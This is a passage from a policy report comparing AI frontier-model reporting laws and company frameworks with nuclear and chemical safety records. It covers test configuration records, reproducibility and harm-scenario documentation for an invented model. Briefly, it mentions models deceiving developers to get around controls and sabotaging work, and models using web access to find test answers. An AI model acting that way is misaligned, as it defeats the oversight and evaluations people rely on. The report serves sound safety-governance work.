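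The second is a transparency report, due by the time a company releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need only supply basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their framework. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this.

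SB 53 doesn't define how detailed a summary must be. The developer of M1 could state that it had tested the model for help with biological weapons, that the results fell below its threshold, and that one outside group had taken part. That summary would arguably satisfy the act even if it left out what the tasks were, how hard the testers tried and what people could do without the model. The act excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form. A developer that relies on this exclusion needs a baseline for what people can do without the model, but the act doesn't explicitly require it to publish one.

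The third document is a large developer's confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer sends this summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

Under SB 53, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must then describe and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act sets no other storage period, so it creates no general duty to keep transcripts, scores or code. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company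 relying on that exception would need evidence of what it knew at the time, which gives it a reason to keep better records than the act requires.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment made the act much more like California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

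The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, still differs from SB 53 in some ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any departure from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries. The office can also consider additional reporting requirements when it makes rules, so New York could require more without new legislation.

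New York also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about what the model can do.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of a developer's compliance, which no other state requires. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) adds that the state has reserved AI regulation to itself, so its cities cannot write their own rules.

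The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes the published framework and the audits compulsory from 1 January 2028, and requires a similar disclosure statement a year earlier. Within 30 days of receiving the full audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The risk summaries must also be machine-readable, to help people verify claims about models. This format will make companies easier to compare, but verification still depends on data that a summary can leave out.

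| Document | Author | Reader | Main contents | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | Companies that sign the code, for models with systemic risk | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Justification, risk analysis, evaluations, samples and safeguards | Market release, or up to 15 business days later | None under the code; 3% of yearly sales for breaches of the AI Act |
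| California framework | Large frontier developers | Public | Approach to ten subjects | Review every year; changes published within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| California transparency report | Frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only | Public | Basic facts, assessment summaries and results | By release | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| California internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
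| New York equivalents | As in California | Public, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, with a more detailed framework | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois equivalents and audit report | As in California; an independent auditor writes the audit report | Public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | As in California, with machine-readable summaries and audit findings | Framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

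In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. For a company with yearly sales of $10 billion, the EU maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times the state maximum for a first violation. A large company could treat a single state fine as a minor expense, but it probably couldn't ignore the publicity from a lawsuit.

The European and American rules also differ on what developers must report after an incident and how soon. A signatory of the EU Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must then submit a final report covering the chain of events and the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. The states define a "critical safety incident" mainly by death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. Developers must report one within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

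The break-in at Hugging Face could fall outside the states' definition. If nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion, it would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

### Company frameworks and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

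The laws leave much of the substance to frameworks that the companies write themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, added a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months, alongside the system cards for individual releases. Each report covers the risk from the company's models as a whole. This suits risks that build up across several models, or that come from models the company uses internally and never sells. Readers still need the system cards to find out what a particular model could do.

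The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on two internal documents. A capabilities report gives the evidence on whether a model has reached a threshold, and a safeguards report describes the protections. An internal advisory group reviews both and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for deployment.

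The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. The company also aims, but does not firmly commit, to inform governments if such a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

In California, SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. An early allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company had treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

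OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project disputed OpenAI's reading of the framework and doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy.

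OpenAI's interpretation may be the one it always intended, but the text was too ambiguous for outsiders to know that. An internal note dated before the release, stating which safeguards applied and why, would be much better evidence than an explanation given after the complaint. The dispute also shows that SB 53 gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks, because precise ones are easier to break. Nuclear plant operators have less room to be vague, because professional bodies write the standard their assessments must meet.

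### Compared with the industrial duties

The nuclear, chemical and medical device regimes share six basic duties. The EU Code's written requirements match several of them, and the state laws match fewer.

| Common duty | EU Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | Matched: the model, its versions and expected uses | Weaker: intended uses and basic product facts |
| Explain how harm could arise | Mostly matched: risk scenarios, modelling and estimates | Weaker: summaries of assessments |
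| Identify the safeguards | Matched: safeguards, with their limitations | Weaker: the general approach, plus steps taken for the model |
| Show what the company did about problems | Weaker: how outside evaluators' input affected the decision | Mostly missing: Illinois auditors make recommendations, but no state requires a record of how the company resolved them |
| Keep the account current | Matched: updates after material changes, and usually every six months for leading models | Weaker: a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model |
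| Let outsiders examine it | Mostly matched: full report to the AI Office, supporting documents on request | Weaker: published summaries, with access for auditors in Illinois from 2028 |

The code requires more frequent updates than the nuclear and chemical rules, which allow four or five years between scheduled revisions. But AI models change much faster, so a report can be out of date before its six-month update is due.

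Both sets of AI rules are weakest on following up on problems. A US chemical employer must document how it resolved each recommendation, but an AI developer could publish an outside evaluator's critical report, say that it had considered the findings, and release the model anyway. The EU Code requires a plan to correct departures from a company's own framework, but that requirement doesn't cover criticism of the framework or of how the company tested a particular model.

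The AI rules do not require a regulator's decision before a model is released. The operator of a new upper-tier chemical site in Great Britain must wait for the authority's conclusions on its safety report before starting operation. An AI developer can release a model on the day it files its Model Report, or before the full report arrives, and the state laws let it publish the transparency report on release. Prior review would slow releases, and the AI Office might not have the staff for it. The experts who led the code's drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. But under the present rules, a regulator that finds a serious gap in the record will usually find it after customers have the model.

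None of the AI rules requires, as the nuclear standard does, documentation that would let an outsider reproduce the result. The EU Code comes closest, because it treats reproducibility as part of good evaluation and calls for the methods, scoring and elicitation behind each result. It also requires developers to compare scores across versions of the model. In the three states, a transparency report can give a test result without identifying the version that produced it.

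## Recording which system was tested

A nuclear operator has to show that its risk assessment describes the plant it is running. Under Regulatory Guide 1.200, a PRA must represent the plant "as-built and as-operated", as far as the decision at hand requires. The equipment that builders installed can differ from the drawings, and the way staff run it can differ from the manual. The NRC therefore expects analysts to use four kinds of information:

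- design: the equipment that the analysts count on to protect the core, how the pieces depend on each other, what starts automatically, and where everything stands
- operation: the procedures that staff actually follow, and the plant's operating history
- maintenance: the tests and repairs that take equipment out of service, and for how long
- engineering: the limits of the equipment and its safety margins.

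Analysts then check these sources on a walkdown, an inspection of the plant on foot. Some facts can be found only this way. Suppose the drawings of the invented plant show emergency generators with separate cooling, but the analysts find that one pipe supplies cooling water to all of them. A break in that pipe could disable every generator, so the failure rate of 1 in 100 might be far too low.

Analysts cannot walk through a nuclear plant that is still being designed, so the NRC accepts a probabilistic risk assessment of the plant as its designers intend to build and operate it. It expects walkdowns once the plant exists. An AI developer that tests an unfinished checkpoint is in a similar position.

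### The AI configuration record

A configuration record lists everything about the tested system that could have changed the result. It should cover the checkpoint identifier, post-training stage, system prompt, tools, agent software, computing budget per task, safeguards, test dates, and differences from the released version. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes most of these fields for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Nine countries and the European Union agreed on similar advice for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

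A model's trade name doesn't identify which checkpoint was tested. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of about 100,000 published test results and had to work out that "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" could all refer to the same model. McCaslin and colleagues' sample entry avoids this ambiguity by giving each tested version a timestamp down to the second. Reports should also record the post-training stage alongside the identifier, because later training can add skills or teach the model to refuse, and either would change the score.

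The system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's first message. A model told to be a cautious assistant may decline tasks that it would attempt if told to be a "senior research scientist". Tools also affect results, because a model that can run code can calculate instead of guessing, and one with web access can look up facts. It can also look up the test answers, so evaluators need to check the transcripts when a model with web access scores high. The agent software determines how much the model sees of its own earlier work at each step, how often it may retry, and when it has to stop.

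Developers usually express the computing budget as a limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular, found that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*, models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. AISI also built a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model it tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

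A fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first, so a system may fail them only because the run ended early. Mistaking this for inability is a bad error in a dangerous-capability assessment, because long tasks are probably closer to a real attack than short ones. If the report states the budget, readers can at least suspect the error.

Safeguards can make a model look less capable than it is, because scoring software may count a refusal as a failure. Testers often disable the safeguards for this reason, but the training that removes refusals can also reduce the model's ability. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model that scored better with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. They recommend testing both versions. Testers should record which version produced each score.

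The same weights can also perform differently depending on who runs them. A provider may store the weights at lower precision to save money, or limit how much text the model can take in, and a faulty setting can degrade the model without anyone noticing. The International Network therefore wants evaluators to record the provider. Test dates also help, because they let a reader check whether a test ran before or after a provider changed its settings.

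The final field records how the tested version differs from the released one, so that readers can judge whether the other fields still apply. If a developer has tested only an earlier version, McCaslin and colleagues want the model report to include an estimate of the gap in capability, though they accept a short qualitative description.

Published results rarely include all the basic information needed to repeat a test. Reuel and colleagues checked about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for a minimal set of fields, and 96.5% lacked at least one. For ordinary benchmarks, the set was the token limit and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Agent tests also needed an evaluation plan and its limits, and no agent result included either. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders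 had filled in 16.6% of the minimal fields on average, and the developers had filled in none.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The database draws heavily on leaderboards and automatic conversions, so a setting that a developer disclosed only in a long PDF could count as missing. Most of the benchmarks also measure ordinary skills, and developers may document tests of dangerous ones more carefully. But a reader who finds a score on a leaderboard still doesn't have the setting if it appears only in the PDF.

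### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI benchmarks, published unusually clear evidence of how much a system's configuration affects its score. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The games test general reasoning, not weapons or hacking skills, so they are relevant to dangerous-capability records only because they show that a score applies to a particular configuration.

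*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives a best score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard test software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own context management. The full results also vary with "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
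| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the software. When both systems run at high effort, the difference in software alone produces a gap of 45 percentage points. The effort setting makes a large difference with the standard software but almost none with the other. A record that gave the effort setting but not the software would therefore omit most of what a reader needs.

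The cause is mainly memory. With the standard software, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative software keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of losing them.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in settings that raise its models' scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an even larger gap.

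News coverage soon stopped mentioning the configuration. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower figure came from the standard software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage did the same. When both models used the standard software, the improvement was about 55 points, not 92. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result with clear labels.

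The right score to use depends on the decision. The standard software is better for comparing companies, because every model works under the same conditions. If the benchmark measured something dangerous, I would expect the higher score to matter more for a dangerous-capability assessment, because an attacker will use whatever works best.

The two settings are also available to attackers, since OpenAI uses them in its own products and offers them to any developer who builds on its models.

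### What an outsider could inspect in place of a walkdown

A developer can fill in every field and still get some wrong. An outside inspector can check the entries in three main ways: reading logs, comparing cryptographic hashes and rerunning the tests.

The International Network recommends keeping complete logs of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. If another model graded the answers, evaluators should keep that model's logs as well. They should also note the exact version of the test code and label each run as debugging, development or final. An inspector can then check the configuration record against this material. For example, the record is wrong if it gives a budget of 2 million tokens but the logs show runs stopping at 500,000.

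Logs are limited as evidence because the developer produces them and could edit or withhold some, and because they may be incomplete even when everyone is honest. For example, ARC Prize couldn't see the hidden reasoning that its software preserved for Astra, so part of the model's work was hidden in the configuration that scored highest.

A cryptographic hash shows whether two files are identical. The developer runs the model's weights file through a standard function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. If the developer gives the string to a reviewer on the day of the test, the reviewer can later repeat the calculation on the released weights and compare the strings. Anyone can do this if the weights are published,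 but the developer of a closed model has to give a trusted inspector access to the file.

Matching hashes show only that the weights are the same, so the system prompt and the agent software need separate hashes. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a harmless change of file format alters the hash as completely as another month of training would. A hash also does not prove that this particular model was the one tested. To prove that, the test server would have to calculate the hash as it loads the weights and write it into the log.

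Rerunning the test on the released model checks its behaviour directly, but the answers won't match exactly. Outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because providers process requests in batches. The developer should therefore record the results of several runs. If five original runs scored between 41% and 45%, a rerun at 43% supports the record, while a rerun at 60% suggests that the configuration has changed.

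An outsider will often need the developer's help to rerun a test. Customers normally get the model with its safeguards on, so refusals could lower the score, and the test questions may be secret. The developer could solve both problems by giving a vetted reviewer the questions and a version of the model without safeguards.

Walkdowns also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Outside testers are most likely to find these problems if they use their own software as well as the developer's. OpenAI discovered how much ARC Prize's settings mattered by replacing them with its own, and an outside tester could discover something similar about a developer's test.

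### The record for M1

Suppose the developer of M1 has finished an agent test and plans to release the model on 9 June 2026. Its configuration record might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Field | Tested system | Planned release |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | M1-c41, saved 4 May 2026, with hash | M1-c46, saved 29 May 2026, with hash |
| Post-training stage | Before the final round | Complete |
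| System prompt | Test prompt, version 3 | Product prompt, version 8; business customers can write their own |
| Tools | Code interpreter | Code interpreter and web search |
| Agent software | Version 2.1, which drops the oldest messages | Version 2.3, which summarises them |
| Computing budget per task | 2 million tokens | No fixed limit for paying customers |
| Reasoning effort | High | Customer's choice |
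| Safeguards | Content filters off; refusal training reduced | All on |
| Provider | Developer's own servers, full precision | Developer's own servers, lower precision |
| Dates | Tests ran 6–15 May 2026 | Release on 9 June 2026 |

Almost every row differs, which is realistic for a developer working to a release date. Turning the safeguards off probably raised M1's score above what an ordinary customer would get. Most of the other differences work in the opposite direction, because the released model will have more training, web search, a better memory and a larger budget. The developer has no good reason to assume these effects cancel out.

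A qualitative note that the two versions are "broadly similar" would satisfy McCaslin and colleagues' standard. Astra's results show that such a note could be badly misleading, because a change to the agent software's memory looks minor in a written description.

The developer could instead run a sample of the tasks on checkpoint M1-c46 with the release tools, the new agent software and a budget of at least 30 million tokens, keeping the safeguards off. It should rerun the same sample on the original configuration so that it doesn't mistake chance variation between runs for a real difference. If the scores are close, the May results can reasonably stand for the released model. If the new configuration does much better, the developer should repeat the whole test before 9 June or postpone the release.

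The comparison needn't cover every row. The nuclear duty extends only as far as the decision requires. If a change to the product prompt affects only M1's tone, the developer can record it without testing it separately, but should write down why it considers the change harmless, because a reviewer may disagree.

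## Describing the harm scenarios

The configuration record identifies the version of M1 that the developer tested. The developer has to describe the harm it was testing for separately, in a scenario. Nuclear analysts write a scenario for every accident they model, and they follow rules about which accidents they may leave out.

### What a nuclear scenario contains

A nuclear scenario has five parts. The table fills them in for the invented plant that loses its outside power.

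| Part | Meaning | Invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | A disturbance that equipment or staff must deal with to prevent core damage | Loss of outside power, 0.05 times a year |
| Success criteria | The minimum that each safety function has to achieve | One emergency generator starts, or operators restore power in time |
| Sequence | What happens, in order | Outside power fails, the generators fail, and the operators run out of time |
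| Dependencies | Ways in which one failure causes another or makes it more likely | Both generators use the same cooling pipe |
| End state | Where the sequence finishes | Core damage |

The success criteria can change the result a lot. Suppose the plant has two emergency generators, and each independently fails to start in 1 case out of 10. If one generator is enough, the plant loses emergency power only when both fail, which happens in 1 case out of 100 (0.1 × 0.1). If the plant needs both, it loses emergency power when either fails, which happens in 19 cases out of 100 (1 − 0.9²). With the same equipment, needing both generators instead of one raises the core-damage frequency from 0.00005 to 0.00095 per year. The NRC expects success criteria to come from engineering analyses of the actual plant by people trained in the computer codes they use.

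Dependencies have a similar effect. If the shared cooling pipe fails 1 time in 100, the chance of losing both generators roughly doubles, from 1 in 100 to about 2 in 100 (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01). Testing each generator separately wouldn't reveal the added risk.

The IAEA, an intergovernmental body that promotes nuclear safety, describes the sequence in more detail in TECDOC-1511, a technical guide it has since replaced. Every sequence must end in success or failure, and success means a condition that the plant can maintain. A plant has not reached that condition if its tanks hold only enough water to cool the reactor for about 24 hours.

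The guide also discourages optimism about the staff. If a sequence depends on an action missing from the emergency procedures, the analyst must either assume that operators fail to take it or investigate whether they could, for example in a simulator. If the procedures permit an action that would make the accident worse, the analyst must include it. AI developers need to be similarly careful about defenders, because it is tempting to assume that a hospital's IT staff will notice an intruder.

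The ASME/ANS standard has three documentation requirements for accident sequences, numbered AS-C1 to AS-C3 in the 2009 edition that the NRC endorses. AS-C1 is the general instruction to write for peer reviewers and later users. AS-C2 requires analysts to document how they developed the sequences and treated dependencies, including their inputs, methods and results. According to the standard, this typically includes:

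- the link between each initiating event and the model of what follows
- the success criteria and the basis for them
- a description of how each accident unfolds, with its timing, the procedures that apply, the physical conditions it creates, its dependencies and its end state
- the operators' actions, with timing that a reader can trace to the analysis of human error
- the connection to the later analysis of radioactive releases.

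AS-C3 covers the sources of model uncertainty and the assumptions that go with them.

The nuclear standard excludes sabotage, so this format has no field for an attacker. An AI scenario needs a field for the attacker's skill, resources and goal, because the success rate at every later step depends on them.

### When analysts may leave a hazard out

Analysts begin with a long list of hazards that could affect a plant, such as earthquakes, floods and high winds, and then drop those that contribute little. The NRC recognises three grounds for this screening:

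- The hazard meets the criteria in the agency's Standard Review Plan, in the 1975 edition or a later one.
- The design-basis hazard has a frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year, and the chance of core damage if it occurs is below 1 in 10.
- The core-damage frequency from the hazard is below 1 in a million per year.

The design-basis hazard is the event that engineers designed the plant to withstand, such as wind of a particular speed. Both numerical grounds require a "demonstrably conservative" analysis, meaning one that clearly errs towards overstating the risk.

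The two figures in the design-basis test multiply to give the core-damage limit:

0.00001 per year × 0.1 = 0.000001 per year

A design-basis event that stays below both figures must therefore have a core-damage frequency below 1 in a million per year. The reverse isn't true. An event with a frequency of 0.00005 per year that damages the core in 1 case out of 100 is too frequent for the design-basis test, but its core-damage frequency is 0.0000005 per year, so the analyst can still drop it. A conservative analysis also has to allow for storms stronger than the design-basis one, which the multiplication leaves out. These storms are rarer but more likely to damage the core.

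By comparison, the invented power-loss sequence, at 0.00005 per year, is 50 times the core-damage limit.

These limits assume a plant with an ordinary level of risk. Some new reactor designs have a total core-damage frequency from internal events of less than 1 in a million per year, and the NRC wants analysts to adjust the screening values for them. Otherwise an analyst could drop a hazard that posed more risk than the rest of the plant's calculated total.

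Small omissions can also add up. Thirty hazards at 0.0000009 per year would each pass the core-damage test, but together they would contribute 0.000027 per year. Under the NRC's guidance on fires, analysts who use numbers to screen out part of a plant still add its estimated contribution to the total fire risk. Areas they screen out on qualitative grounds add nothing to the total, although analysts re-examine them when they study fires that spread between compartments.

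The IAEA's guide adds that low frequency alone doesn't justify dropping certain events with potentially severe releases, such as those that bypass the containment building. For some uses, analysts should also keep other rare events, because a change in how the plant tests and maintains its equipment could make them more common. The record must list the events analysts kept and those they screened out, with the rationale, so that the next analyst can reconsider an exclusion without having to rediscover it.

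### Reasons for selection and exclusion

Many US chemical plants must justify their choice of accident scenarios but do not have to calculate how often each would occur. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires them to analyse how far an accidental release could reach beyond the site, and 40 CFR 68.39 lists the records they must keep. For the worst case, the operator records the vessel or pipeline and the substance it selected, its assumptions and parameters, and its reasons for the selection. The operator must also describe the alternative scenarios it identified, which are more likely than the worst case, along with its assumptions and its reasons for selecting specific ones.

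In both cases the assumptions include any controls the operator expects to limit the release, and their effect on its quantity and rate. If the operator records the assumption that a wall around a tank will hold back half of a spill, a reader can work out what would happen if the wall failed. The operator also keeps its estimates of the release, its method for calculating how far the substance would travel, and its data on the people and environment in range.

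A rationale for selecting some scenarios only indirectly explains why others were rejected. The rules for US nuclear waste repositories address rejected scenarios explicitly. Analysts work from a list of features (such as a fault in the rock), events (such as an earthquake) and processes (such as corrosion) that could affect the buried waste over thousands of years.

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores waste from the US nuclear weapons programme deep underground. Under 40 CFR 194.32, an application to show that the plant meets EPA's disposal standards must list all the processes and events that might affect the disposal system, identify which ones the assessment includes, and document why it omits the rest. The assessment need not consider anything with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million per year at a constant rate. That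 is a hundred times lower than the reactor limit of 1 in a million, but the reactor limit applies to core damage, while this one applies to the event itself.

For the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, 10 CFR 63.114 requires a technical basis for including or excluding each specific feature, event or process. The applicant must evaluate a feature, event or process in detail if omitting it would significantly change the calculated radiation doses or releases over the first 10,000 years. AI developers could apply a similar test to harm scenarios more easily than a frequency cutoff, because they rarely know how often an unusual kind of misuse would happen but can often judge whether including it would change the decision to release a model.

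### Scenarios in AI rules and model reports

Under the EU Code, a company must develop a suitable number of scenarios, in suitable detail, for each systemic risk it identifies. It then models how the harm could come about and estimates its probability and severity, in numbers or in words. Every company that signs the Code must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company therefore can't ignore cyberattacks, but it decides which ones to describe. Unlike the repository rule, the Code does not explicitly require a company to list the scenarios it rejected and give its reasons.

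STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, links scenarios to individual tests. Under its threat-relevance criteria, a report should explain which capability a test measures, how that capability relates to a threat, and what result would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks it. The report should also include a sample question and answer. These criteria make it harder for a developer to present an impressive score without explaining why it is a concern. But they apply only to the tests a developer ran, so a report could satisfy all of them without mentioning a scenario the developer never considered.

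Wisakanto and colleagues try to find those missing scenarios. They criticise evaluations for relying on a limited, preset list of harms. They also warn that people writing a safety case may define the model's context so narrowly that it excludes inconvenient risks. In their framework, a risk pathway starts with one of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of a subject, or an "affordance", meaning an input, configuration or feature of its surroundings that enables it to act. The pathway ends with harm to individuals, society or the biosphere. Assessors describe the steps in between and consider how the harm could grow as it spreads.

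To find pathways, assessors take one aspect of the system at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while holding the others constant, and consider what new harms become possible. For M1, they might keep its hacking knowledge the same but imagine it with a much larger computing budget. An attack that seemed unrealistic in a test with 2 million tokens per task might then look achievable. This case is realistic because the developer plans to release M1 with no fixed limit for paying customers.

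Wisakanto and colleagues accept that covering more scenarios means analysing each one in less detail, and they defend "a mediocre answer to the right question". This trade-off is reasonable when a developer is choosing what to assess. But when a release decision depends on a single step in one pathway, the more detailed nuclear format is better.

Some developers disclose what they left out, but their reasons often would not pass a nuclear safety review. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it had run no evaluations of its own for chemical weapons because it had prioritised biological risks. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The disclosure helps readers, but prioritising biological risks doesn't show that the chemical risks are small, just as a nuclear team's focus on fires wouldn't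 justify leaving floods out of its analysis.

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI sets formal capability thresholds for a category of risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research, along with long-range autonomy, the ability at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It removed persuasion from the framework and planned to address it through other policies.

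Publishing the criteria lets outsiders challenge these choices. Measurability is the most questionable criterion, because a severe risk doesn't become smaller when nobody has a good test for it. Under ISO 14971, a medical device manufacturer can't drop a hazard just because it is hard to measure.

### The scenario for M1

Suppose M1's developer is concerned about extortion groups that break into an organisation's computers and demand money to restore service. The groups in this scenario have little technical skill. With every figure invented, they make 1,000 attempts a year and gain entry in 10% of them. Without AI help, they spread to critical systems in 5% of the cases where they gain entry, and 20% of those cases cause damage above the developer's threshold:

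1,000 per year × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 event per year

| How the attempt ends | Attempts per year |
|---|---|
| The group fails to gain entry | 900 |
| The group gains entry but does not reach critical systems | 95 |
| The group reaches critical systems, with damage below the threshold | 4 |
| The group reaches critical systems, with damage above the threshold | 1 |

The four rows add up to 1,000, so every attempt has an end state. One event a year is an average. If events were independent, about 37% (e⁻¹) of years would have none, so a single year without an event would not prove the estimate wrong.

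The record entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Scenario M1-S1, version 1, written on 20 April 2026, before testing |
| Actor | Extortion groups with little technical skill and no state support |
| Initiating event | A group tries to break into a large organisation; repeated tries against the same organisation within 30 days count as one attempt |
| Success criteria for defenders | Prevent entry, contain the intruder before it reaches critical systems, or restore service before losses pass the threshold |
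| Sequence | Attempt, entry, spread to critical systems, damage |
| Dependencies | Organisations that are easy to enter may also be easy to spread through; one flaw in common software could expose many organisations at once |
| End state | Losses of more than $100 million from one attack |
| Frequency without AI help | 1 event per year |
| Where M1 could help | Spreading from the point of entry to critical systems |
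| Main assumptions | M1 does not change the number of attempts, the rate of entry, or the share of cases that cause damage above the threshold |
| Evidence | Sources for each figure are in the data record |

The entry describes the attack in enough detail for a reviewer to check the arithmetic, but not enough to help anyone carry it out. It defines an attempt because the 10% depends on that definition. If an analyst counted every fraudulent email as a separate attempt, there would be far more than 1,000 attempts a year, and the share that got in would be much lower.

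The dependencies affect which data the developer can use. The 5% figure has to come from attacks in which the group had already gained entry. If the organisations that were breached tend to have poor defences throughout, a figure based on average organisations would be too low. A flaw in common software creates a different problem, because it could produce several severe attacks in one year and none for several years afterwards.

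Reviewers could also challenge the main assumptions. For example, M1 could make attacks cheap enough for more groups to try, which would raise the figure of 1,000 even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. If the assumption is written down, a reviewer can replace it and recalculate.

The developer also records two scenarios that it excluded:

| Excluded scenario | Reason | When to reconsider |
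|---|---|---|
| The same groups attack satellite control systems | At most 0.01 events per year, below the limit of 0.02 that the developer set before testing | Reports of more than one attempt in a year |
| State-backed groups carry out the attack in M1-S1 | The developer judges that their staff can already do what M1 might help with | M1 matches specialists on long tasks, or an outside specialist disagrees |

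For the satellite scenario, the developer's invented incident records suggest no more than one attempt in 20 years, or 0.05 per year. The developer then assumes that every attempt gains entry and spreads to critical systems, and keeps the 20% chance of damage above the threshold:

0.05 per year × 1 × 1 × 0.20 = 0.01 events per year

Using the unaided 5% here would be a mistake. Some attacks are rare only because few people have the skill for them, and a capable model could remove that obstacle. A developer that screened scenarios by their unaided frequency could drop the ones its model would make more likely. Setting the steps M1 might affect to 100% avoids this, although the result still depends on the number of attempts staying low.

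The reason for excluding state-backed groups is weaker. Even if their staff learned nothing from M1, it could save them enough time to attack more organisations, and their attacks might do more damage. An outside specialist who reads the entry before 9 June can raise this objection while the developer still has time to add the scenario.

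## Recording which data were used and which were left out

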